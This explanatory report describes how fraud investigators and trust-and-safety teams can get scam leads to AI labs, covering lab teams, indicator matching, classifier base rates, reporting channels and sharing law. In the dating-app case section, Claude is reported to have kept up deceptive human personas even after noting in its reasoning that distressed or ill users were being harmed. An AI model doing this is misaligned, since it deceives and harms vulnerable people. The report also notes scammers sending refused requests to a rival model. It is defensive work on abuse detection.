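# How fraud investigators and trust-and-safety teams get what they know to frontier AI labs, and what the labs do with it

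## What fraud and abuse teams know, and who in an AI lab can act on it

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Fraudsters use these models much as other customers do, to write messages, translate conversations and produce images, and the labs employ people to find and stop them. But the damage happens outside the labs. Fraud investigators at banks, payment firms, telecoms companies and police forces deal with it, as do trust-and-safety teams at online platforms, which write rules on abuse, detect violations and act on them. In this report, a "frontline team" is any of these groups, meaning people outside a lab's research staff who handle abuse cases.

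Frontline teams can usually tell how a scheme worked on its victims and what they lost, while the lab can usually tell what the fraudster typed into its model. Combining this knowledge requires a way to pass findings to the lab and someone there with the authority to make changes.

### One scam, seen from outside the lab

In an invented case, a retired teacher clicks on a paid advert on a social network for a gold-trading club, and "Daniel" starts writing to her on a messaging app. Daniel is six workers in a scam compound who take shifts and use a chatbot to turn their messages into natural English. After three weeks of friendly and then romantic chat, they show her Daniel's supposed trading profits. She registers on the club's website, pays in £500, watches the balance grow and pays in more. When her bank queries a large transfer, a "compliance officer" from the club phones to coach her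 through the bank's questions. When she tries to withdraw her money, the club demands a release fee. By the time she reports the fraud, she has sent £41,000 to four accounts.

This kind of scheme is familiar. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) divides such schemes into the "ping" (first contact), the "zing" (stirring up emotion) and the "sting" (taking the money). Real networks mix romance with fake gold and cryptocurrency investments in this way.

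The teacher's bank has records of the payments, details of the accounts that received them, and her description of what happened, perhaps with screenshots of the chat. It can ask the receiving banks where the money went next. It doesn't know who wrote Daniel's messages or what tools they used.

The social network has the advertiser's account and the card used to pay for the advert. The messaging platform can see that Daniel's profile contacted three hundred strangers in a week, that many of them blocked it, and that the same device runs dozens of other profiles. If the service encrypts its messages, the platform may not be able to read them until a user reports the conversation. The telecoms firm has the number, time and length of the compliance officer's call, and a record of the two hundred other people that number rang the same day.

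Police tend to get involved last but may learn the most. If officers seize phones and laptops from the compound, they can find the scripts, the list of targets and possibly the chatbot account, still logged in. Such finds are rare and may come a year after the teacher lost her money.

Some of what these teams know is a list of indicators, which are technical traces that can be matched, such as a domain, phone number, wallet address or IP address. The club's web address and the number the compliance officer called from are both indicators. The teams may also know the method of operation, which is how the scheme works step by step: the advert, the three weeks of courtship, the small first deposit, the coaching call, the release fee. A description of the method should stay useful for longer than a domain, because the compound can buy a new domain in minutes but will be slower to give up a script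 that works.

### What the lab has, and what it lacks

The people behind Daniel used a chatbot, and the lab that runs it has their prompts and the chatbot's outputs. It also has whatever they gave at sign-up (an email address, a phone number, a payment card) and the IP addresses they connected from. These records can show in detail how a criminal business works. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian network that OpenAI investigated. OpenAI could read the network's messages to targets, its forged passports and stock-purchase confirmations, and its records of workers' debts and disciplinary fines. But OpenAI could not quantify the total losses or confirm the individual losses that the scammers mentioned to one another. It had opened the case on a lead from WhatsApp. A lead is information from outside a lab that causes the lab to open or widen an investigation.

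Victims appear in a lab's records, mostly indirectly. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes scammers pasting in their targets' replies and asking the model to continue the conversation. Some potential victims also ask the model themselves whether a message is a scam. OpenAI estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it to run them. But the lab seldom has a payment record that confirms a loss, or a complaint that links a particular conversation to a crime.

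The missing complaint matters because single requests often look innocent. "Make this sound warmer: did you sleep well, I thought of you at breakfast" is a reasonable request for a translation tool. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the same problem with a network of deceptive dating apps that had Claude play the people on them. The deception was "not visible from inside any exchange". OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that criminals may also use different models at different points in their work, so one company could hold Daniel's translations while another holds the forged trading certificates.

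### Who decides what inside a lab

A report from the teacher's bank could help at least five groups in a lab. Their titles vary between companies, and at a small lab one person may do several of these jobs.

| Group | What it decides | What it could use from a frontline team |
|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence | Which cases to open, which accounts belong together, who is behind them | Indicators, with dates; the names and wording the scammers used |
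| Safeguards engineering | What automatic systems look for, and how sure they must be before they act | Many real examples, including honest messages that look similar |
| Policy | What customers may and may not do, and where the line falls in doubtful cases | Cases that the present rules miss or describe badly |
| Model training | How the model itself responds to a kind of request | Recurring patterns, with a view of what a good response would have been |
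| Capability and risk evaluation | What to test before release, and whether the results call for more protection | Evidence of how much AI added to the harm |

Threat intelligence is analysed information about who is attacking, how, and with what infrastructure. The term also covers the team that produces it. Anthropic's team investigates serious misuse and, according to its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), works with the rest of the Safeguards organisation to improve defences. Safeguards, in general, are everything a lab uses to prevent misuse of a deployed model, including trained refusals, classifiers, account checks, monitoring and bans. OpenAI splits the investigative work. Its Intelligence and Investigations team produces findings that help other teams write model policies and build protections, and the team's job advert, *Technical Abuse Investigator*, lists fraud among the specialisms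 OpenAI wants. A separate threat intelligence team sits under Security, and *Technical Threat Investigator, Threat Intel Engineering* describes its work as closer to hacking than to romance scams. The bank's report belongs with Intelligence and Investigations, though an outsider is unlikely to know that.

The engineers' main tool is the classifier, a separate model that reads prompts or outputs and flags or blocks certain kinds. Anthropic builds its classifiers from specially instructed or trained versions of Claude and runs several at once on the same conversation (*Building safeguards for Claude*, 2025). When a classifier flags something, the system can add instructions that steer the model's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer. The flag can also help staff decide whether to warn or ban the customer.

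Policy staff write the usage policy, a lab's published rules on what customers may do with its models, but their influence extends beyond it. In *Safeguards Policy Analyst, Fraud & Scams*, another job advert, Anthropic makes one person responsible for the fraud rules, the guidelines behind the fraud classifiers, and helping engineers turn policy into "training signals". The same person maintains the feedback loop between threat intelligence, policy and enforcement, and consults outside fraud specialists. If a bank could send its report to only one person at the lab, this analyst would be a strong candidate.

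Model training is harder to change. Anthropic says its Safeguards staff work with the fine-tuning teams, who shape a model's behaviour after its initial training. Together they discuss how Claude should behave, and when a problem comes up they can update the reward models, which score the model's answers during training so that it learns to favour some over others. They can also change the system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployed model receives. In Anthropic's wording, Safeguards staff influence these choices, so they have to persuade a second team, which has other goals, to act on a fraud finding.

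The evaluators' work is even further removed from fraud. Before a release, Anthropic tests whether a model keeps to the usage policy, in areas such as child exploitation and self-harm. For high-risk domains, such as cyber attacks and weapons capable of mass casualties, it tests how much the model would help an attacker. Anthropic does not give fraud as an example for either kind of test. It also brings in outside evaluators, including the UK AI Security Institute and the research organisation METR.

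All these descriptions come from the labs' own web pages and recruitment adverts, which show how a company means to divide the work. In a July 2026 advert, Anthropic admitted that its fraud and scam enforcement was "handled reactively and in fragments", with no single owner, and sought someone to build it into a programme. The advert, *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Fraud & Scams* (2026), covers both fraud against Anthropic itself, such as stolen cards and abused promotional credits, and the use of Claude to cheat third parties, which is what happened to the teacher. It lists deep experience of payment fraud as a minimum requirement but experience of impersonation and social engineering only as preferred, so the new owner might well start with the stolen cards.

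The hiring suggests that labs want frontline knowledge, which they can get partly by employing people who have it. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) lists financial scams among the subjects for which Anthropic was seeking analysts that month. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, previously built the trust-and-safety organisation at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, according to RSA Conference's *Jacob Klein*. Anthropic also advertised for someone to investigate fraud and scams and maintain relationships with outside intelligence partners (*Technical Scaled Abuse Threat Investigator*). Even if a lab employs a former bank investigator who understands a bank's reports, it still needs the bank to send them.

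### The route a finding travels

Suppose the bank does send it. Its finding then has six steps to get through.

1. **Observation.** An investigator at the bank compares three complaints and notices that Daniel, "Marcus" and "Stefan" sent nearly identical messages. One of them begins with a stray line offering "a more natural version of your text".
2. **Report.** She writes up the case and sends it to the lab, directly or through some shared channel.
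3. **Match to accounts.** Staff at the lab search their records for the domain, the phone numbers and the distinctive phrases.
4. **Investigation.** If they find an account, they read its activity, look for others connected to it, and work out what the operation was doing.
5. **Remedy.** The lab does something about it.
6. **Reply to the sender.** The lab tells the investigator whether her information matched anything and what came of it.

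A good report can still fail at the third step. The bank's strongest evidence is the set of account numbers that received the money, but those will appear in the lab's records only if a scammer pasted them into a prompt. The website address is more likely to match, because the compound may have asked the chatbot to write the site. The lab also needs tools to do the matching. After investigating North Korean workers who had obtained remote jobs under false identities, Anthropic improved its tools for storing indicators from public and private sources and comparing them with activity on its own service. Matching can catch accounts very early. In another North Korean operation, Anthropic's automated systems banned two accounts before anyone had typed a prompt. The operators were using addresses and domains that Google and the security firm Silent Push had already reported.

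In *Threat Intelligence*, Anthropic also describes its workflow in six stages: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen, share. The workflow begins inside the lab, with "intelligence partners" as one of several sources of detection, so it leaves out the bank's first two steps. In the last stage, the team shares what it has learned with governments, partners and the public "when relevant". No stage is for replying to the person who sent the lead, though Anthropic may well do so in practice. A bank that hears nothing cannot tell whether its indicators were useless, arrived too late or led to account closures, so it has little basis for deciding what to send next time.

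### Five kinds of remedy

The fifth step hides the largest differences. A remedy is what a lab does about a finding, and there are five kinds.

The lab can **ban accounts**. Bans are the most common action on public record, or at least the easiest to count. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 of those bans on appeal, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* page, which gives no separate figure for fraud.

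A lab can add detection, such as a classifier for the pattern investigators found. Anthropic began building one after a data-extortion case in 2025.

A lab can **change its usage policy or access rules**. It might forbid something the rules didn't cover, or limit a capability to customers whose identity it has checked.

A lab can **change model training** so that the model itself responds differently. Anthropic said it was doing this after Claude helped Chinese security bodies with surveillance work that it should have refused.

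It can also **change an evaluation or release decision**. Before releasing Claude's computer-use tool, Anthropic found in tests that it could increase spam, and developed new detection and enforcement, including a way to switch the tool off for suspect accounts.

A ban affects only one customer. If the lab closes the accounts behind Daniel, the compound loses its translator until somebody registers again with a new email address and card. A second compound running the same script is unaffected. OpenAI has found that large scam centres very often respond to disruption by trying to restart with slightly altered behaviour. One operator whom Anthropic banned in May 2026, in a case about biology research, was back within days.

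Detection and training respond to the request, regardless of who makes it. A classifier that recognises the sequence of courtship, investment and release fee could catch the second compound on its first day, as well as a third that no bank has heard of yet. A trained change in behaviour applies wherever the model is used, including by customers who reach it through a reseller. Neither gives complete protection, because a scammer can switch to another company's model. The operator in the biology case built a system that sent a competitor the requests Claude would refuse.

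The wider remedies also affect legitimate users. Couples who do not share a language translate affectionate messages, novelists write about con men, and the bank's own trainers may want a sample scam to show new staff. The lab needs to know which accounts are Daniel's to ban them, and a few good indicators may be enough for that. Before it changes what the model does for all users, it needs to know what distinguishes Daniel from a shy man with poor English, and how often it would confuse the two. That requires knowing the method of operation from many cases, with evidence of the harm, which the frontline teams have and the lab mostly lacks.

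A report can fail to match any account, or it can match one and lead to a ban. Neither outcome changes how the model responds to the next scam compound that uses it.

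## Writing up a fraud case and sending it to a lab

The bank's investigator has three complaints from customers who met "Daniel", "Marcus" and "Stefan", and good reason to think a chatbot wrote the messages. The lab she is reporting to has never heard of any of these people. However good the rest of her evidence is, the lab can't tell which of its own customers she is writing about unless something in her file also appears in its records of accounts and prompts.

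### What can link a case to an account

Exact wording is usually the best link between a fraud case and the lab's records. If the scammers copy a translation out of the chatbot and send it unchanged, the teacher's phone and the lab's servers hold the same sentence, with timestamps a few minutes apart. The wording has to be distinctive, since thousands of honest users will have asked for some version of "good morning, did you sleep well?".

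Distinctive text can be unrelated to the crime. The administrator of several child abuse sites on the dark web described his use of ChatGPT to an undercover US federal agent and shared specific prompts and answers (Stanford CIS, 2025). In one prompt, according to heise online's *Precedent*, he asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. Few other people are likely to have typed that question. Investigators used these exchanges in a warrant that ordered OpenAI to hand over the user's other conversations and the names, addresses and payment data on the account.

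The victim's half of a conversation can be just as useful, since scammers often paste it into the model. They may edit their own lines before sending them, but they have no reason to edit the victim's messages before pasting them in.

Whole threads are more useful to a lab than selected messages. In a 2025 case that OpenAI describes, people who joined a WhatsApp investment group saw half a dozen members discussing their trades. The scammers had generated every member's part and translated the conversation from Chinese in a single block, so a victim's screenshot of it would have corresponded to one piece of model output.

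Other evidence varies in how likely it is to match.

| What the frontline team has | Where the lab might have it too | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Images, such as forged certificates or profile photos | Images the model made or the user uploaded | Cropping and compression change the file; another company's model may have made it |
| Domains and app names | Prompts about building or advertising the site | The scammers built it without the model |
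| Address of a server that a scam app uses | Logs of where requests came from | Many customers can share one address |
| Email address, phone number or card the scammer used | Sign-up and billing records | Throwaway accounts and stolen cards |
| Wallets and receiving bank accounts | Prompts, if a scammer pasted them in | Usually absent |
| Size of the loss, call records, the bank's case number | Almost never | No match, though the loss is still evidence of harm |

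Server addresses matter most when the scam is automated. A program that chats with victims sends requests through an API, an interface that lets one piece of software use another, rather than through the chatbot's website. The lab can log the address those requests come from, and a security analyst who takes a scam app apart may find the same address. Some groups leave traces of both manual and automated use. One network that OpenAI banned posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia and combined manual ChatGPT prompting with an automated chatbot.

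The teacher's bank may overlook how payment details can help the lab. It cannot see what else the owners of the four receiving accounts bought, but the banks that hold those accounts can. If one of the accounts paid for a chatbot subscription, the lab could use the date and amount to look for the billing record.

Resellers make address and card matches less reliable. They obtain access to a model and sell it on, often to people in countries the lab does not serve. Anthropic found one reseller account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, and reports that such services open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen cards. A matching address might therefore be shared by many unrelated people, and a matching card might have been stolen from another victim.

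### What to put in the report

A report on the teacher's case might read like this (the details are invented):

> We believe that a fraud group is using your chatbot to write and translate messages to victims in the UK. On 14 May at 21:07 UK time, "Marcus" sent one of our customers a message that began "Here is a more natural version of your text". We attach three complete conversations, with times, and the original image files. The group controls the trading site named below, which was live from 2 March until at least 30 May. We also attach a phone number, which may be spoofed. The scheme starts with a paid advert on a social network, followed by about three weeks of friendly and later romantic messages. The victim deposits around £500 and sees false profits. When a bank questions a larger payment, a "compliance officer" phones to coach the victim. Anyone who tries to withdraw money has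 to pay a release fee. Three customers lost £97,000 in total, according to our payment records. We have no figures from other banks. Police are investigating, so please contact us before you close any accounts. You may pass the domain to other companies, but not the conversations. Please tell us whether anything matched.

The stray line and its exact time give the lab something to search for, and the complete conversations give it more text to try if that fails. The dates on the domain matter because scammers abandon domains and other people may buy them. The bank also separates what the group controls from what it may only have borrowed. Without that distinction, a spoofed number could lead the lab to an innocent person. Anthropic does much the same in its published indicators for the dating-app case described below, where it dates a proxy address to April 2026 and lists only infrastructure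 it believes the operators controlled.

When no indicator matches, staff can search by the method of operation instead. An analyst who knows about the coaching call can look for prompts that ask for a script to get a customer past a bank's questions. Banks could also include a few false alarms, such as a case where a customer's new boyfriend seemed suspicious but turned out to be real. These would help the people who build classifiers, and labs will struggle to find them elsewhere.

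The report should give separate figures for people contacted, people who paid and money lost, and explain where each figure comes from. It should also make clear what the AI evidence shows. A stray line about "a more natural version" suggests that a chatbot was involved but doesn't show which company runs it, so the investigator may need to write to several companies. Before she does, she has to check which of these details the law lets a bank send.

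### A dating-app fraud that looked like ordinary roleplay

Anthropic's case GTG-15001, published in September 2026, shows why the facts around a conversation matter. (GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", Anthropic's label for actors it finds abusing AI.) A China-based app studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people, mainly in the US, and Claude produced about 2.36 million messages. That averages up to about 94 messages per person, or nearly seven a day.

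Users swiped through a feed with roughly three AI personas for every real person. Messages and matches used up a quota, which users refilled by buying in-app coins, so a longer conversation could bring in more money. The studio instructed Claude never to admit that the personas were automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to take conversations through a fixed series of stages. The apps also generated fake likes and visitors, and tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot.

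The studio recruited gig workers for anything Claude could not do. They made live video calls and followed users back on social media, and the studio paid them per call and per follow. Their typing was partly automated, with a smaller model from another company proposing three replies and the worker tapping one.

The system prompt read like that of an ordinary roleplay or companion app. Many people knowingly use such apps and may well want the chatbot to stay in character. The deception was in the advertising, which told users they were meeting real people, and the money came from the coin shop, but neither appeared in the conversations. In a small number of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, including some in which users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, the model identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in persona.

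Anthropic credits no outside lead with opening this case. Several outsiders had access to facts that could have made the fraud easier to recognise.

If Apple or Google had told Anthropic that a particular studio's app store listings promised human matches, Anthropic could have compared the promise with a system prompt that forbade the personas to admit they were automated. The stores might also have noticed that the apps came from one source, although the studio used different class names in each app's code to defeat similarity checks. The studio also built a screen that appeared only during store review, and it could hide the redirect to outside payment processors from reviewers. Anthropic learned about the review screen from the studio's developer documentation and gave Apple and Google the evasion details and the publisher identities.

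Anthropic's account does not say how many users bought coins, how much they spent, how many asked for refunds, or whether the same merchant stood behind several brands, all of which payment firms could have reported. *Anthropic披露AI相亲骗局* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, points out that the account also gives no losses and does not mention whether any user went to the police. *AI交友App詐騙* (林, 2026), from Taiwan, adds that the figure of 25,000 counts people who chatted and should not be read as the number who paid or lost money. KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps* cites FBI data showing that romance-scam losses rose 38% last year to nearly $1 billion, but nobody has worked out what share, if any, went through these apps.

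A victim could have linked the conversation to the money. 林 advises anyone who suspects such an app to keep payment receipts, transaction numbers, chat records, the other person's account name and the platform's claims about who its members are, and to check the payee on the bill. The developer's name and store page are also worth saving, because app names such as this network's DORA, DONI, ROMI and LOVIA are easy to confuse. The chat records could match Claude's output, and the payee could lead to the payment firm.

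Even then, no single lab could have matched everything on the victim's phone. Claude wrote the personas' messages, another company's model suggested the gig workers' replies, and an image-editing model produced the profile pictures. A victim who sent Anthropic only a picture would probably have got no match. Anthropic shared its findings with the other labs after its own investigation. Such sharing is one way around the problem, but it depends on one lab recognising the case first.

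### How a lead changes the odds

Even when a conversation contains signs of fraud, a lab has to find it among a very large number of honest ones. Suppose that 100 conversations in a million are scams, and that the lab's classifier flags 90% of scams (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of honest conversations (its false positive rate). Suppose the lab also follows a lead to a group of accounts with 1,000 conversations, half of them scams, and runs the same classifier on them. All these numbers are invented.

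| | No lead | With a lead |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Scams among them | 100 | 500 |
| Scams flagged | 90 | 450 |
| Honest conversations flagged | 9,999 | 5 |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.9% | 98.9% |

Without a lead, more than 99 flags in 100 are wrong. If a reviewer needs five minutes per flag, the lab would spend about 840 hours to confirm 90 scams. With the lead, it would spend 38 hours to confirm 450 scams.

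The reason is easier to see in odds:

*odds that a flagged conversation is a scam = odds before the flag × (sensitivity ÷ false positive rate)*

A flag from the classifier multiplies the odds of fraud by 0.90 ÷ 0.01, or 90, with or without a lead. Without a lead, the odds start at 1 to 9,999 and end at about 1 to 111. With one, they start at 1 to 1 and end at 90 to 1. To reach 90 to 1 on the full million conversations without a lead, the classifier could wrongly flag only one honest conversation, so its false positive rate would have to be 10,000 times lower.

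Real leads would not work as well. The honest conversations in a narrowed set may come from customers of the same reseller or from other dating apps, and look more like scams than the average conversation. If the classifier wrongly flagged 10% of these honest conversations, 90% of its flags would still be right. A lead also wouldn't help find victims of groups that no outsider has reported, so the lab still has to search the full million.

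Anthropic's *Our approach to user safety* acknowledges that its detection models produce both false positives and false negatives. It also says that Anthropic can temporarily make detection more sensitive for users who repeatedly break its rules. A higher rate of false alarms is easier to accept in that group because it already contains more offenders.

For the dating apps, the calculation overestimates the classifier. If the deception does not appear in a conversation, a model that reads one conversation at a time may have a sensitivity far below 90%, and such a weak signal will add little even when the starting odds are better. A lead's value for these apps would come mostly from the store listing or the complaint itself.

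### Cases that outside information helped to open

In July 2026, OpenAI published a case that began with a WhatsApp lead, but it does not say what the lead contained. Following the lead, OpenAI found a coordinated network of accounts, probably in or near Poipet, a Cambodian city that public reporting has repeatedly linked to scam compounds. The network ran romance and investment scams, offered fake gambling bonuses, and impersonated police to demand fines.

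OpenAI then learned things that a messaging service would have had trouble seeing. Users were writing adverts for "chatter" jobs in Poipet that promised flights, meals and work permits, and some conversations referred to apparent detention and escape attempts. OpenAI estimated from the scammers' own messages that they may have dealt with hundreds of targets. Individual losses appeared to run to thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not confirm them.

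A bank might have been able to confirm the victims' payments. The scammers told victims to send screenshots of their transfers as proof of payment, and the victims' banks would have records of the same transfers. If a scammer uploaded one of the screenshots to ChatGPT, OpenAI would have had the payment details too. OpenAI shared indicators with industry partners and authorities after it banned the accounts, so a bank could in principle have received some of them.

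Meta, which owns WhatsApp, had already worked with OpenAI to disrupt a scam centre in Cambodia, as it announced in August 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the scammers offered payments for fake likes, recruited people into a pyramid scheme and promoted cryptocurrency investments, using Meta's apps as well as TikTok and Telegram. According to Security Affairs' *WhatsApp cracks down on 6.8M scam accounts in global takedown*, they used ChatGPT for the first WhatsApp messages and then moved victims to Telegram. Meta and OpenAI would each have seen only part of this activity.

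In another 2025 case, OpenAI was lucky enough to see both the scammers' requests to its model and what arrived on a target's phone. The scammers sent bulk texts to US phone numbers, one of which belonged to an OpenAI investigator. The text invited the investigator to the WhatsApp group with the staged conversation. After WhatsApp banned their groups, the scammers used the model to write an excuse blaming false reports by a competitor, and the investigator received that too. OpenAI also says that it and Meta each shared information that contributed to further investigation and enforcement.

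In each of these cases, the named outside partner is Meta or WhatsApp. This makes sense because a messaging platform has the scammers' accounts and often their phone numbers, and employs investigators who do work similar to OpenAI's. None of the case descriptions names a bank, telecoms firm or police force as the source of the first lead. Labs may have received such leads without mentioning them, since a bank could have good reasons to stay anonymous.

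### Where to send it without a personal contact

WhatsApp's investigators are, in OpenAI's word, "peers", and presumably know whom to call. The bank's investigator has to start with the contact pages.

The closest thing OpenAI has to an open channel for such reports is a web form, *Report Content*. OpenAI asks for direct links to the offending content, any other helpful information and, if the sender thinks the content is illegal, a detailed explanation that names the law. A UK bank could cite the Fraud Act 2006, but it would have more trouble providing links, because the form is meant for content on OpenAI's own services and the bank has messages on a customer's phone.

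The reporting buttons inside OpenAI's products have the same limitation. According to OpenAI, users can report a ChatGPT response, a shared conversation, a custom version of ChatGPT, an advert or a forum post. OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?* explains that users can report a shared conversation without signing in, but Daniel is unlikely to have published his.

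A bank that enters the gold-trading club's domain also risks having its report sent to the wrong team. OpenAI says its Model Quality team may review reported domains and apply filters so that ChatGPT does not rely on unreliable sources. Filtering would help if ChatGPT were recommending the club, but it would not find the ChatGPT user who wrote the club's messages. The investigator should therefore say in her first line that she is reporting a suspected *user* of ChatGPT.

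Anthropic's public routes are no better suited to her case. *Report, block, and remove content from Claude* covers content in Claude's answers and in conversations that users have shared. It also invites safety reports by email, with enough detail for staff "to replicate the issue". The bank can't replicate anything because it has the message but not the prompt. Anthropic has described its user-safety inbox as a place to report erroneous, biased or offensive responses from Claude. The bank could send a fraud lead there, but nothing in that description suggests that a fraud investigator will read it. Anthropic also reserves the right to stop processing notices from people who often send manifestly unfounded ones, which is a reason for the bank not to forward every romance-fraud complaint it gets.

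Police have clearer instructions, but mostly for requesting data about a user through the labs' legal channels, not for giving a lab information. OpenAI takes government requests through a portal run by Kodex and sends everyone else back to the Report Content form. Anthropic's *Law Enforcement Requests* gives an email address and asks for the agency, a contact person, a description of the inquiry and any subpoena or warrant.

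Police requests for user data also run into the matching problem. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, requires a request to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue" and give the period it covers. In the US, police need at least a subpoena for basic account information and a warrant for the content of conversations. Foreign police may have to go through a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which one government asks another to obtain evidence. A detective who has only Daniel's phone number may not be able to make a valid request, although verbatim prompts were enough in the dark-web case.

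Delay is a further problem. OpenAI will preserve a user's data for 90 days on a valid request, and for another 90 if police ask again, but warns that it may not otherwise keep the records. If officers seize the compound's phones a year after the teacher's last payment, the matching conversations may be gone. OpenAI's emergency procedure requires a danger of death or serious physical injury, so the loss of £41,000 would not normally qualify, though a trafficked worker held in the compound might. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* records 620 government requests for non-content data, 146 for content and 28 in emergencies from January to June 2026. These figures cover every kind of investigation, with no separate count for fraud.

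A bank could also go to court and serve OpenAI with a civil subpoena. But in civil cases OpenAI notifies users before it discloses their data, where the law allows and it considers notice appropriate, so the bank might alert the scammers.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to name contact points and accept notices of illegal content. This adds a few ways to reach the labs, but none specifically for banks. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* directs authorities to the Kodex portal, people reporting illegal content to a web form, and users with other questions to an AI chat interface or a phone line. Anthropic's *Online Safety Contacts* gives one email address for government officials and another for EU users.

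So a bank without a personal contact can send a report to both companies, but neither has a public route designed for evidence of a scam that happened elsewhere. On these pages, neither company names a fraud team or asks for details that would help one, such as message times, indicators, how the scammers operated or losses. If the scammers used WhatsApp, the bank may do better to send its evidence to WhatsApp and ask it to forward the evidence to the lab, since that connection has already led to an investigation.

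An investigator may not get an answer through any of these public routes. Anthropic doesn't promise one on its reporting page. OpenAI should confirm receipt of a report submitted through its form, but if it then acts on a violation, it undertakes to notify the owner of the content rather than the investigator.

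## What the law says about sharing fraud and misuse information

The bank's lawyers will want to read the investigator's report before she sends it to a lab. They may have no objection to sharing the trading site's domain but worry about the three complete conversations. They may also cross out a sentence she thought was harmless: "Police are investigating, so please contact us before you close any accounts."

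Legislators wrote most of the relevant rules for other situations. Money-laundering law mainly deals with what banks tell suspects and one another, and US cybersecurity law deals with hacking. Lawyers have to work out how these rules apply to a bank that wants to tell an AI company about a romance scam, and cautious ones often advise sending less than the statutes allow.

### Secrecy about suspicious transactions

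If the teacher's bank were American, it would probably have to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit. The bank must not disclose the SAR, or anything that would reveal that it exists, and an employee who does so wilfully risks up to five years in prison. But FinCEN's regulations exempt the underlying facts, transactions and documents from this secrecy. The bank can tell a lab that "Marcus" sent a certain message at 21:07 and that the victim then made a payment, as long as it doesn't reveal that it filed a SAR.

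The regulations give two examples of permitted disclosures: to another financial institution for a joint SAR, and in certain employment references. The list is not exhaustive, but the absence of AI labs may concern a cautious lawyer. A sensible precaution is to write the report to the lab from the case documents instead of copying the SAR, and to leave out the SAR's reference number and filing date.

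The teacher's bank is in the UK, where the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 makes "tipping off" an offence punishable by up to two years in prison. A bank employee can commit it by disclosing that the bank has reported a suspicion, or that a money-laundering investigation is under way, if the disclosure is likely to prejudice an investigation. Telling the lab could do so even though the lab isn't a suspect, because it might close Daniel's accounts at once, and the compound might then move the money. That is why the lawyers object to the sentence about the police.

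The Act exempts disclosures made to detect or investigate a crime, which seems to fit the investigator's report. Her lawyers may still not want to rely on the exemption for a letter to a US software company. They can avoid the need for it by having her write "Please contact us before you close any accounts", which makes the same request without mentioning the police. EU countries have their own tipping-off rules.

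### Personal data in the conversations

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's very similar version require the bank to have a legal basis for sharing personal data. The teacher's consent would help with sharing her own messages, and with the bank's separate duty to keep its customers' affairs confidential.

The bank won't ask for Daniel's consent to share his data. It can rely on its "legitimate interests" instead, if the disclosure is necessary and his interests don't outweigh the bank's. The GDPR's preamble lists fraud prevention as a legitimate interest. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removes this balancing test for disclosures that are necessary to detect or prevent crime.

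Some of the bank's evidence needs extra justification. Weeks of romantic messages may reveal details of a victim's health or sex life, which the GDPR protects more strictly than other personal data. The GDPR also restricts data about criminal offences, although the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 allows some disclosures to prevent or detect unlawful acts. The four receiving accounts are difficult because their owners may be criminals, students who rented out an account, or earlier victims. Account numbers rarely match anything in a lab's records, so the lawyers can reasonably ask why the bank needs to send them.

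They may also want to remove the victims' half of each conversation, which would protect the victims but also remove some of the text most likely to match. The bank could instead send one or two distinctive but unrevealing lines from each victim, with the times, and offer the rest if those lines match.

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the main federal law on financial privacy, more clearly allows US banks to share fraud information. Banks normally have to let customers opt out before sharing their personal information with an unrelated company, but not when they share it to protect against fraud. The recipient can use the information only for that purpose. The GDPR also limits reuse for new purposes.

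These limits affect what the lab can do with a report. To ban an account, the lab needs to search for a message only once and can then delete it. To build a classifier, it may need to keep many reported conversations. If it wanted to train a general-purpose model on them, it would have to justify a use even further removed from the victim's case. A cautious bank lawyer might forbid both the classifier and the general-purpose training in the covering letter.

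Sharing how the fraud was carried out raises far fewer problems. The bank can usually describe the method without identifying anyone, and privacy law does not restrict such a description. The bank could therefore send a confidential document for matching accounts and an anonymized one that the lab may keep and use to improve its classifiers and training.

### What the lab can send back

In the US, the Stored Communications Act generally bars companies that carry or store electronic communications for the public from disclosing their content, with exceptions including user consent and protecting the company's own rights or property. It is unclear whether chatbot conversations count as such communications, but OpenAI requires US police to get a warrant, which is consistent with treating them that way. If the Act does apply, the bank generally can't get Daniel's prompts with a civil subpoena,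 because US courts have mostly held that civil subpoenas don't override the Act.

The Act has different rules for sign-up details and login addresses than for other information. It restricts when a company may give these records to the government, but lets the company give them to a private organisation such as a bank. European privacy law or the lab's own promises to users may still prevent a lab from sharing them with that organisation.

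None of these rules explains a complete lack of reply. A reply such as "Some of your indicators matched, and we closed nine accounts" discloses no conversation and very little personal data. A lab's lawyer might worry that an outsider could send phone numbers just to find out who uses the chatbot. The lab could reduce that risk by replying only to organisations whose identity it has checked, and by saying how many indicators matched but not which ones. The bank would then learn less about what to send next time.

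### A safe harbour for banks, but not for labs

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets US financial institutions that register with FinCEN share information with one another about possible money laundering or terrorist financing, and shields them from liability if they follow the rules. Under FinCEN's 2020 guidance, they can share information about suspected fraud if it may involve money laundering. If the teacher's bank were American, it could ask the four receiving banks who controls the accounts, and perhaps whether any of the accounts were used to pay for a chatbot subscription.

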